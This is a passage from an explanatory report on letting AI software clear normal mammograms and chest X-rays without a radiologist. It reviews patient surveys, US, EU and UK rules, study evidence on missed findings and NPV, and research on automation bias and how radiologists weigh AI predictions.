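Patients may not want software to make the decision alone. For *Patient Perception of Artificial Intelligence Use in Interpretation of Screening Mammograms*, Ozcan, Dogan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 518 people having mammograms at a US centre in 2023. Only 23 (4.4%) accepted interpretation by AI alone, while 368 (71%) preferred AI as a second reader. About three quarters said they knew little or nothing about AI, so their opinions may change.

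British polling is less useful for judging public views on clearing cases without human review. In a public poll commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% supported some use of AI in radiology if there was sufficient clinical oversight. That figure includes both people who want a doctor to read every image and people who would be satisfied if doctors supervised the software. *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) reports that the National Commission also found that public support depended on human oversight, which can again mean either arrangement.

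None of these results shows how many women would stop attending if software cleared mammograms. If 5% of 100,000 women stayed away, and they had the same cancer risk as the rest, the programme would fail to screen 35 women with cancer, the same number that the invented system misses. A programme could respect individual choice by offering a human reading to anyone who asked for one. But if most women answered as the American patients did, the software would save almost no readings.

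### What the law requires

Some laws require a person to review each case, while others require only that people can oversee the system:

| Rule | What it covers | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| US mammography regulations | Mammograms | Interpret each examination |
| FDA category for triage software | Software that puts cases in order | Read each case, whether or not the software flags it |
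| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI, including many medical devices | Oversee the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Usually, review a decision on request |
| UK radiation regulations | X-rays, CT scans and mammograms | Evaluate each exposure |

In the United States, mammography regulations require a written report on every examination, naming the physician who interpreted it, so a company that won FDA authorisation for software to clear mammograms would still face a second legal barrier. These regulations do not apply to other kinds of imaging.

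The FDA allows triage software only to reorder cases. The American practice parameter calls diagnostic use "off-label" (outside the software's authorised purpose) and advises radiology practices against it unless they have made an informed decision to do so. A manufacturer has asked the FDA to exempt some detection, diagnosis and triage software from review before sale. The American College of Radiology (2026) responded that only sites whose users can interpret the images without the software should receive the exempted products. The exemption would make products that assist radiologists easier to sell, but it would not authorise those products to clear cases.

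Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two people to verify each match before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for medical software, which suggests that legislators did not intend it to require human review of every scan. A supporter of the fourth view could reply that people can't override a result they haven't seen.

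These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Clearing is automated, but lawyers can disagree about whether a normal result has a significant effect. Such a result changes little in a woman's life unless it is wrong, in which case she may miss the chance of early treatment. If the article applies, a clinic that uses health data needs her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A woman who consented could still ask for a person to review her result.

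National programmes can set stricter rules. Christiane Kuhl, a German radiologist and president-elect of the European Society of Breast Imaging, said in AuntMinnieEurope's *How's AI working in breast cancer screening in Europe* that Germany's screening programme does not let AI replace a radiologist's reading.

In the United Kingdom, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require a recorded clinical evaluation of each patient's exposure. Under NHS guidance, only trained and qualified people can be responsible for that evaluation, and software may support their decisions but not replace them. Amendments in 2024 extended the equipment requirements to software, but the Royal College of Radiologists' *IR(ME)R* describes it as assisting the person doing the evaluation.

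The British rule depends on whether a scan uses ionising radiation, not on how dangerous a miss would be, so it covers a mammogram but not an MRI scan of the same breast. This difference could become important, because Schiaffino and colleagues describe a research model that dismissed 40% of normal breast MRI scans without missing a cancer.

The UK rules may also change. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government has yet to announce which it will adopt. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework is sufficient. The respondents were self-selected, and the result does not show that they agree on whether software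 should have more freedom or less.

### When there are too few readers

People who hold the other views reply that requiring a person to read every case can also lead to deaths. Healthcare in Europe reported that Nancy Pham, a radiologist at Stanford, told the RSNA's 2025 meeting that imaging volume is growing faster than the supply of radiologists. If a hospital has a backlog of several weeks and a person must read every scan, a patient with a treatable tumour may wait weeks behind hundreds of people with nothing wrong.

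The invented system would clear 64,580 mammograms, with 35 cancers among them. Reading them all would take a radiologist about 700 hours at 39 seconds each, the average for tagged examinations in PRAIM. If she caught 90% of the cancers, she would find one about every 22 hours. If the cancers were hard to see and she caught only half, she would find one about every 40 hours. If she could find equally serious disease faster among patients who are waiting, reading the low-risk mammograms first would do more harm than good.

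Adding AI while keeping every human reading does not usually solve the shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists reports that AI had no effect on workload in 56% of radiology departments and increased it in 37%, so at most 7% saved work. The American College of Radiology told the US health department that radiologists often spend extra time checking the software's output. These reports cover many kinds of software, most of which was never meant to replace a reading. MASAI did save work, but only because the standard practice it started from used two readers.

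According to the second view, radiologists shouldn't read the safest mammograms because the needless recalls outweigh the cancers found. This objection applies even where radiologists have plenty of time.

Supporters of human review can answer that hospitals may use a shortage as an excuse to cut costs. In March 2026, Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said the hospitals could replace many radiologists immediately if regulation allowed it. According to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*, a San Diego radiologist responded that such administrators are "a danger to patients".

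*The Long-Range Nature of Informatics*, from the American College of Radiology, acknowledges that countries with a worse shortage of radiologists may take risks with AI sooner, but it does not endorse those risks. Someone who opposes letting software clear cases alone only because it has not yet proved as safe as a radiologist has less reason to object where no radiologist is available. For someone who believes that every patient is entitled to a human decision, the shortage is a reason to train more people to read scans, although patients will have to wait in the meantime.

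## What counts as a miss: evidence from chest X-rays

In breast screening, a miss is an undetected cancer, which a biopsy can confirm. A miss is less clearly defined for chest X-rays, which often show things that make no difference to the patient, such as an old rib fracture, a small scar on the lung or wear in the spine. If software clears an X-ray with a healed rib fracture, someone has to decide whether that counts as a miss, and the software's NPV depends on that decision.

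Radiologists have not agreed on what a normal chest X-ray is, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. An X-ray that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one. The studies reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* used between 9 and 75 categories of abnormality.

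The definition also affects how many false alarms are counted. In an NHS evaluation, *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, software flagged 112 of 458 X-rays that radiologists had called normal. Some of those flags may have marked real findings that the radiologists did not think needed follow-up.

### Two Danish studies

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of ChestLink, a product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit, on X-rays of 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen area. Chest radiologists sorted the X-rays into four groups: normal, unremarkable (only minor findings), critical and other remarkable. They found 1,100 abnormal in some way, including 617 that were critical.

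ChestLink's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for radiologists' original reports. Much of this gap comes from how a miss was defined. The reports missed 299 abnormal X-rays, but 190 of those had only unremarkable findings, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. The hospitals involved do not routinely report such findings, so a radiologist who noticed a worn vertebra and left it out of the report was counted as having missed it.

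Plesner and colleagues warned against comparing the two sensitivities. Oxipit designed ChestLink to avoid misses, even if that meant many false alarms. It identified only 28% of the normal X-rays as normal, compared with 91.8% for the radiologists.

ChestLink cleared 130 X-rays, 10 of which were not normal. Nine had only unremarkable findings, such as an extra rib or slight wear in the spine. The tenth showed a subtle pneumonia in a 44-year-old man with chest pain and breathlessness, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023). The radiologist had also reported this X-ray as normal, and a CT scan five hours later showed the pneumonia.

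The published figures are enough to calculate NPV under three definitions of a miss:

| What counts as a miss | ChestLink: misses in 130 cleared | ChestLink's NPV | Reports: misses in about 693 called normal | Reports' NPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any abnormality | 10 | 92.3% | 299 | 57% |
| Any remarkable finding | 1 | 99.2% | 109 | 84% |
| Critical findings only | 1 | 99.2% | 39 | 94% |

The radiologists' NPV is 57% or 94% for the same reports, depending on what counts as a miss. ChestLink does better in every row, partly because it clears only the most clearly normal X-rays, while radiologists have to decide about all of them. Its 99.2% NPV is also very uncertain, because with one miss in 130, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4%.

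The group's second study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), treated X-rays with only minor findings as negative. It tested a different product, Annalise Enterprise CXR, on 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software can detect 124 findings, and its developer considers 39 of them unremarkable, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*.

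Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 of the X-rays remarkable and 730 unremarkable. The researchers then tried three clearing thresholds. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* gives the number of remarkable X-rays detected at each, from which the misses and NPV follow:

| Sensitivity | X-rays cleared | Share of unremarkable X-rays cleared | Misses | NPV |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
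| 99.9% | 180 | 24.5% | 1 | 99.4% |
| 99.0% | 356 | 47.1% | 12 | 96.6% |
| 98.0% | 409 | 52.7% | 24 | 94.1% |

Lowering the software's sensitivity from 99.0% to 98.0% clears only 53 more X-rays, and 12 of them are misses. RSNA reported that one X-ray missed only at the 98.0% setting showed a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist who originally read it had sent the patient for a CT scan.

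### Equal numbers of misses, unequal harm

In the 2024 study, one chest radiologist also graded the misses by severity, without knowing whether the software or the original report had made them. He called a miss critical if he would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether anyone had already acted on the finding, or asked for follow-up imaging. He called it clinically significant if he would expect the finding to lead to some action, and insignificant if the finding belonged in the report but needed no action.

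To compare like with like, the researchers set the software to the same sensitivity as the reports, 87.2%, so that each missed 158 remarkable X-rays:

| Severity of the miss | Software | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

The software made almost twice as many critical misses as the radiologists, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The smaller differences in the other two grades could easily be due to chance. Plesner suggested that radiologists do better because they know why the patient had the X-ray, information the software lacks.

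The software made as few critical misses as the radiologists' reports only when its sensitivity was at least 95.4%. The RSNA's headline finding, that the software's critical misses were no more frequent than radiologists', applies only at those settings, which include all three in the earlier table. At 95.4% sensitivity, the software missed about 57 remarkable X-rays, roughly a third as many as the reports did. Matching the radiologists' overall sensitivity would not have been safe enough, because the software would then have made more critical misses than they did.

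### Errors in the labels

Panels of radiologists can label a few thousand X-rays, but larger studies usually rely on the reports that radiologists wrote at the time. A computer program reads each report and records whether it describes the X-ray as normal. Both the radiologist and the program can be wrong. Because misses are rare among cleared cases, wrong labels can outnumber them even when only a small share of labels are wrong.

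Suppose software clears 10,000 X-rays, of which 50 (0.5%) are true misses. The other 9,950 are normal, but the reference standard wrongly labels 2% of them, or 199, as abnormal. The measured total will be 249 misses, or about 2.5%, five times the true rate. Even with perfect software, 2% of the cleared X-rays would be counted as misses, so the measured NPV could not reach 99%.

If m is the true miss rate and b is the share of normal X-rays that the reference standard labels abnormal, and if it labels every true miss correctly, then:

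measured miss rate = m + (1 − m) × b

Researchers could correct the result by estimating b and solving for m, but only if they knew b very precisely. In this example, an estimate of 1.8% for b would give a true miss rate of about 0.7%, while an estimate of 2.2% would give 0.3%. Having experts recheck the 249 apparent misses is safer.

Rechecking those X-rays removes the false misses, but it cannot find true misses that the reference standard also labelled normal, because the experts don't recheck them. If the standard had labelled 25 of the 50 true misses normal, the experts would confirm only the other 25 and report a miss rate of 0.25%, half the true rate.

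#### The UK silent trial

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a newer version of the Annalise software for a year at five NHS hospital sites. The trial was silent: the software analysed each X-ray in the background while usual care continued. The software classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, it had a sensitivity of 97%, a specificity of 35% and an NPV of 94%.

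With an NPV of 94%, about 750 of the X-rays the software called normal had reports labelled abnormal. The researchers found that the labelling program had mislabelled 412 reports. If all of these were among the 750, more than half of the apparent misses were labelling errors, and the NPV without them was about 97%. Experts reviewed the remaining disagreements and judged 31 to be clinically significant misses, most of them subtle or partly hidden by other structures.

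Storey and colleagues give the rate of significant misses as 0.05%, or about 1 in 2,000. They divided the 31 misses by all 63,083 X-rays, including the 50,661 that the software would have sent to a radiologist. Among the X-rays it would have cleared, the rate was 0.25%, or 1 in 400 (95% confidence interval 1 in 590 to 1 in 280). If the software has cleared a patient's X-ray, the patient needs the second figure. The first can be low even when the software is unreliable. For example, a system that cleared one X-ray in a thousand and was wrong every time would have a rate of only 0.1%.

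### Who decides whether a finding matters

ChestLink's other large test came from primary care in Oulu, Finland, where most patients are less ill than those in the Danish hospitals. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran it on 9,579 X-rays, and it cleared 1,701. A program that read the original reports flagged an abnormality in 202 of those, giving an NPV of 88.1%, but 46 of the flags were mistakes. Two radiologists reviewed the other 156 cases and dismissed the findings in 147 as insignificant or overdiagnosed. That left nine misses and an NPV of 99.5%.

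The nine were four slightly enlarged hearts, four slightly cloudy areas of lung and one small collection of fluid. None was an emergency, and many of the findings that the reviewers dismissed, such as healed rib fractures, clearly did not matter. But the two reviewers were among the study's authors, and they looked only at X-rays that the software had classified as normal, so they knew its result. Another possible source of bias is that one author was from Oxipit, which collaborated on the study and supplied the report-reading program.

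One of the reviewers' rules is harder to defend. The researchers classified all findings visible only on a side image as insignificant, although a radiologist with both the frontal and side images had thought them worth reporting. That version of ChestLink could not analyse side images, so the rule discounted misses caused by a limitation that would also have affected a clinic using the software.

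The definition of a miss made a similar difference at two NHS trusts. In *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked for Behold.ai, evaluated the company's red dot software. Radiologists checked all 930 X-rays that the software called normal and found 36 abnormal. Ten of those had long-standing bone changes, and nine were poor images, such as ones that cut off the top of a lung. Under a looser definition, based on what the trusts' own clinicians would have reported, 22 misses remained. The auditing radiologists judged none of the 36 clinically significant, but with only 930 X-rays, the true rate of significant misses could still be as high as about 1 in 250.

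| Study | X-rays cleared | Misses at first count | Clinically important misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChestLink, Danish hospitals | 130 | 10 (7.7%) | 1 (0.8%) |
| ChestLink, Oulu | 1,701 | 202 (11.9%) | 9 (0.5%) |
| Annalise, five UK sites | 12,422 | about 750 (6.0%) | 31 (0.25%) |
| red dot, two NHS trusts | 930 | 36 (3.9%) | 0 |

None of these products reaches an NPV of 99% in the first count, but all of them do after experts exclude label errors and unimportant findings.

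#### When radiologists disagree

A panel of radiologists is a better reference standard than a single report, but its decision depends on how it settles disagreements. In *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays* (Dyer, Smith and colleagues, 2022), two experienced radiologists independently read each of 4,060 X-rays from nine NHS hospital sites. They agreed on whether the X-ray was normal in only 82% of cases, and a third radiologist decided the rest.

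Red dot classified 751 of these X-rays as normal, and 28 of them were misses according to the final labels, for an NPV of about 96%. In all 28, one of the first two radiologists had also called the X-ray normal. If the study had counted an X-ray as abnormal only when both of them saw an abnormality, the software would have had no misses. Dyer and colleagues, all from Behold.ai, concluded that the missed findings were subtle or subjective. That is reasonable, but a subtle finding can still be important, and one of their examples is a small lung nodule.

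Radiologists also disagree about which missed findings matter. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays with their finished reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist thought 47 of these were clinically relevant findings the reports had missed. The hospitals' own radiologists agreed about 35 of them, including 25 lung nodules, but disagreed about the other 12, roughly a quarter.

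Those 35 also show that reports miss findings that matter. In the UK silent trial, experts reviewed cases where the software and the report disagreed, so an X-ray with a nodule that both had overlooked would have counted as correctly cleared. The true rate of significant misses is therefore probably higher than 1 in 400. ChestLink's only critical miss in Denmark had also been overlooked in the original report. The researchers found it because their panel reread every X-ray. A study that relied on the original reports would have found no critical misses.

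### ChestLink in use

ChestLink received certification in Europe in March 2022, as AuntMinnie reported, and became the first product certified there to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Before that, its maker, Oxipit, had tested it under supervision on more than 500,000 X-rays at hospitals and clinics in six countries, according to Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*. For each new customer, Oxipit first runs ChestLink on the customer's old X-rays to estimate how many it could report.

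Sectra, the medical imaging company that now owns the product, claims a sensitivity of 99.9% in *Oxipit*. Whether the studies support that figure depends on what counts as a miss. In Denmark, sensitivity was 99.1% for any abnormality and 99.8% for critical ones. In Oulu, it was about 96% when measured against the program's reading of the original reports, and 99.8% after the review.

Oxipit also says that ChestLink can automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. It cleared about 18% of the X-rays in Oulu but only 8.5% in the Danish hospitals, where nearly three quarters of patients had some abnormality. Even among Danish outpatients, only 11.6% of X-rays were normal ones that it could have reported. A hospital would probably save less than a third of its reporting work.

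Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania has installed ChestLink for health checks on employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. This is a sensible place to start, since most of these people are healthy. Oxipit (2025) announced a pilot with the Vestre Viken health trust in Norway in June. A hospital in Cyprus has adopted the company's software after a 700-case evaluation, but for what Oxipit calls semi-autonomous reporting.

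The Danish study is the more independent of the two published ChestLink tests described here, and Oxipit cites it as evidence on its performance page. Both tests ran the software on old X-rays, so they cannot show what happens to patients once radiologists stop reading the cleared ones. The tests also involved hospital and primary care patients, who differ from the healthy workers screened in Kaunas.

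Britain does not yet allow autonomous reporting. At the two trusts that used red dot, a radiologist checked every X-ray it labelled normal, nearly always within a day. In August, Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) began using Harrison.ai CXR, the successor to Annalise's product, to decide which X-rays a clinician should read first.

### Counting misses or weighting them

The simplest rule is to count every miss equally. Nobody then has to judge how much a slightly enlarged heart matters, and a company cannot dismiss its misses as unimportant after seeing the results. Such judgments can change the count greatly. In the Oulu study, review cut the number of misses from 202 to 9. Even an honest reviewer may not know enough about the patient to judge, since a slightly enlarged heart may be unimportant in someone with a cough but a useful clue in someone who is short of breath. Counting every miss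 also provides more cases, which makes it easier to notice that software has got worse.

But a plain count of misses is a poor measure of safety because it ignores how serious they are. The software and the radiologists in the 2024 Danish study would look equally safe because each missed 158 X-rays, although 13 more of the software's misses were critical. Developers would also have a reason to send every old rib fracture to a radiologist, which reduces the time saved without protecting anyone.

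The cost-based clearing rule can take severity into account. Instead of multiplying one probability by one harm, it adds up the expected harm of each grade of miss:

expected harm of clearing = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities that the X-ray shows a critical, significant or insignificant finding, and each L is the harm of missing that kind of finding. If a critical miss counts 100, a significant one 10 and an insignificant one 0, the software's misses in the Danish comparison total 3,210 and the radiologists' total 1,840.

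Those weights are invented, but the radiologists would score better at that setting under any weights that rise with severity. Total misses were equal, but the software had more critical misses (27 against 14) and more critical and significant misses combined (78 against 58). The exact weights matter only when one reader makes fewer critical misses and the other fewer significant ones. Someone then has to decide how many significant misses are as bad as one critical miss, which is the same kind of judgement as deciding how many needless recalls are as bad as one missed cancer.

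Weighting misses by severity is the better basis for deciding whether to clear cases, provided the graders cannot bias the result. Most objections to it concern graders who have a stake in the result and know which misses are the software's. Researchers can reduce that problem by setting the grades in advance, using more than one grader and hiding who made each miss, as the Danish study did. They should also publish the number of misses in each grade, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

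## What human readers add on cases a machine would clear

The hypothetical system clears 64,580 mammograms, 35 of them from women with cancer. If a radiologist would have caught a share s of those cancers and recalled a share f of the 64,545 healthy women, then without her review the programme misses 35 × s more cancers and avoids 64,545 × f needless recalls.

Two of the studies give very different values of s. American radiologists caught 63% of the cancers that Mirai would have cleared at its higher threshold. Pairs of Norwegian radiologists caught only 15% of the cancers in the 70% of examinations with the lowest scores. Part of the gap probably comes from follow-up, since the Norwegian total includes many interval cancers that nobody could have seen at screening. Mirai would also have cleared more cancers per thousand mammograms, and more of them were probably easy to see.

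The radiologists in both studies read the mammograms without knowing the software's score. A radiologist who checks low-risk mammograms usually knows that the software has classified them as normal and that almost none of them show cancer. Knowing either fact may change how she reads them.

### Following the machine's suggestion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give the example of a busy radiologist who sees that the software has marked nothing, signs the report as negative without looking closely, and misses a small tumour.

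Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured the bias in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

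| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong BI-RADS category does not always mean a missed cancer, so these figures overstate the danger to patients. But the experiment may also understate it, because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave the radiologists some reason to doubt them. The invented system's "normal" label is wrong once in 1,845 cases. A radiologist who reads 11,000 mammograms a year would see about 7,100 with that label, and only about four of those women would have cancer, so she would have little chance to learn to distrust it.

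*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave readers better protection against AI errors. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. These results cover only false alarms, though, and the danger when software rates a case as low-risk is that it falsely reassures the reader.

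Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested false reassurance more directly. Three radiologists shared the double reading of 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. They first read the mammograms without AI, then reread them at least six weeks later with a commercial AI system's scores and marks. With AI, they recalled 75% of the cancers, down from 81%, while specificity rose from 67% to 86%.

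After seeing the AI results, the radiologists changed individual readings from positive to negative 168 times, and in 57 of those cases the woman had cancer. They changed a reading from negative to positive only six times. Nearly all the changes to negative were on mammograms they had found only mildly suspicious, so they rarely dismissed an obvious cancer because of a low score. This is only partly reassuring, since cancers with low scores are often subtle.

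At a prevalence of 0.7%, the trade would avoid about 440 needless recalls for each cancer missed, well above the 162 that Abbey and colleagues considered worthwhile. But there were many needless recalls to avoid because these radiologists had initially recalled a third of the healthy women, a rate no screening programme would tolerate.

PRAIM provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its radiologists found cancer less often in tagged examinations when they could see the tag than when they could not, but the two groups of women may have differed.

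### Overruling the machine

Radiologists can also trust software too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) found signs of it in France.

Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They saw the first reader's marks, which came from either one of five other radiologists or a commercial AI system, and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. In a random half of the cases, the researchers told them whether the marks came from a person or the software.

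The second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings (84 of 440) when they knew the source, and in 13.6% (60 of 440) when they did not. More than nine in ten of all the corrections removed a false alarm. Knowing the source made the radiologists more critical of the marks, but it may not have made them better at finding cancers that the first reader had missed.

The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the software had correctly marked, and none that a human first reader had marked. They knew the marks came from software in seven cases but not in the other six, so prejudice against AI can hardly explain all the dismissals. The software also raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, which may have made its correct marks harder to believe. The dismissals are enough to explain why the final readings caught 85.2% of cancers when the software read first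 and 90.7% when a person did.

The same study comes close to measuring what a reader adds after a negative result. With each breast counted separately, the first readers missed 52 cancers, and the second readers found 20 of them (38%). The second readers also raised false alarms on 55 of 998 healthy breasts that the first readers had correctly called negative (5.5%). If those rates held for the mammograms cleared by the invented system, human readers would find 13 cancers and make about 3,600 needless recalls, or roughly 265 for each cancer found.

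The rates are only a rough guide, because they combine cases first read by software with cases first read by people. The radiologists also had no earlier mammograms for comparison, and Sossavi and colleagues note that a sample with so many cancers may make readers more vigilant. At a normal cancer prevalence, the study's readers would have recalled 17% to 21% of women, several times the rate in European programmes. One author works for the company that makes the software.

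### Looking for something rare

People miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe and colleagues described it in 2005 in experiments where volunteers searched pictures for objects that appeared either often or rarely. People who rarely find a target stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before answering yes.

Clearing splits one list of mammograms into two with very different prevalences:

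| Mammograms in the invented example | Number | Cancers | Prevalence | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 100,000 | 700 | 0.7% | 143 |
| Low-risk pile | 64,580 | 35 | 0.05% | 1,845 |
| Remaining pile | 35,420 | 665 | 1.9% | 53 |

If the prevalence effect applies, radiologists reading the remaining cases should find a larger share of the cancers and raise more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw a large change of this kind with 758 mammograms. The radiologists who first read them, in ordinary screening, had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. The study's radiologists, reading the same images without AI, recalled 81% and 33%. Nobody had told them that half of the women had cancer, but the researchers think they gradually noticed and became more willing to recall women.

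Prevalence may not explain all of that difference. The study used different radiologists, who had no earlier mammograms for comparison and whose decisions could not harm anyone. A rise from 0.7% to 1.9% is also much smaller than a rise to 50%.

It can be sensible to recall women more readily when cancer is more common. At a prevalence of 0.7%, the change that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw would lead to about 220 needless recalls for each additional cancer found, which is too many if a missed cancer is as bad as 162 needless recalls. At 1.9%, the same change would lead to about 80. The true number would probably be higher, because the healthy women in the remaining pile are the ones whose mammograms look most like cancer.

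A small improvement in reading the remaining cases would make up for the cancers lost by clearing. If radiologists would have caught 63% of the 35 cleared cancers, they need to find 22 more of the 665 cancers in the remaining pile, which raises the share they catch there by 3.3 percentage points. If they would have caught 15%, they need only five more, or 0.8 points.

In AITIC, the software cleared some examinations without human review, which raised the prevalence of cancer in the examinations radiologists read from about 0.8% to 2.1%. The radiologists found more additional cancers in these examinations than were missed in the cleared ones. But they also had the software's marks, which probably explain most of the additional detections.

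Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect the opposite effect when a radiologist reads the low-risk pile. They think she would recall fewer women and miss more cancers, but they did not test a list with few cancers. If they are right, the 63% and 15% are both too high for a radiologist who knows she is reading low-risk cases.

### Choosing a person or a machine for each case

Economists have studied whether radiologists use AI predictions well enough to justify giving them both the case and the prediction. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never had. They then compared the radiologists' answers with the averaged opinion of five experienced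 chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history reduced the average error by 4%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula for how radiologists combine the two sources of evidence:

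log(final odds) = b × log(AI likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

The likelihood ratio measures how far the AI's prediction should move the odds. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only what the prediction added to her own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. When the invented system clears a case, the odds of cancer should fall to a thirteenth of their previous value, but a radiologist with b = 0.26 would only halve them.

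The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. If a radiologist's reading and the AI's prediction are both based on the same faint shadow, she may count that evidence twice. Because of this second mistake, a prediction can make her answer worse. If she only gave the AI too little weight, its predictions would still help her, but less than they should.

The most important finding for clearing cases is that, on X-rays to which the AI gave a probability below 20%, the AI alone came closer to the expert panel than radiologists who used its predictions. The radiologists had information the AI lacked, since among patients with the same AI prediction, they gave higher probabilities to those who had the condition. But they lost more accuracy by combining the evidence badly than they gained from this extra information.

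Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, the AI should decide about half of the cases alone, and a radiologist should be involved in the rest, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

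These shares do not apply to breast screening. The calculation weights a miss as only twice as bad as a false alarm, a ratio inferred from the participants' decisions, while the estimate for mammograms is 162 times as bad. Cases with a probability below 20% also include far riskier ones than a clearing threshold of 1 in 1,700 would allow. The calculation covers one condition at a time, so it leaves out incidental findings a radiologist might notice.

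Later work suggests that it would be hard to solve the problem by choosing the right radiologists. About 48% of the participants improved with AI. But when Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data, they could not use radiologists' experience or unaided accuracy to predict who would benefit, according to Agarwal and colleagues. Martin (2026) found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well. A hospital could test for this skill, although nobody has shown that it can be taught.

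### Separate roles

In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed giving AI and radiologists separate tasks, as RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* reports. The software could prepare the clinical background before the radiologist interprets the scan, or write the report afterwards. Alternatively, a hospital could divide up the cases, with AI clearing normal results, radiologists taking others, and both working together on the rest.

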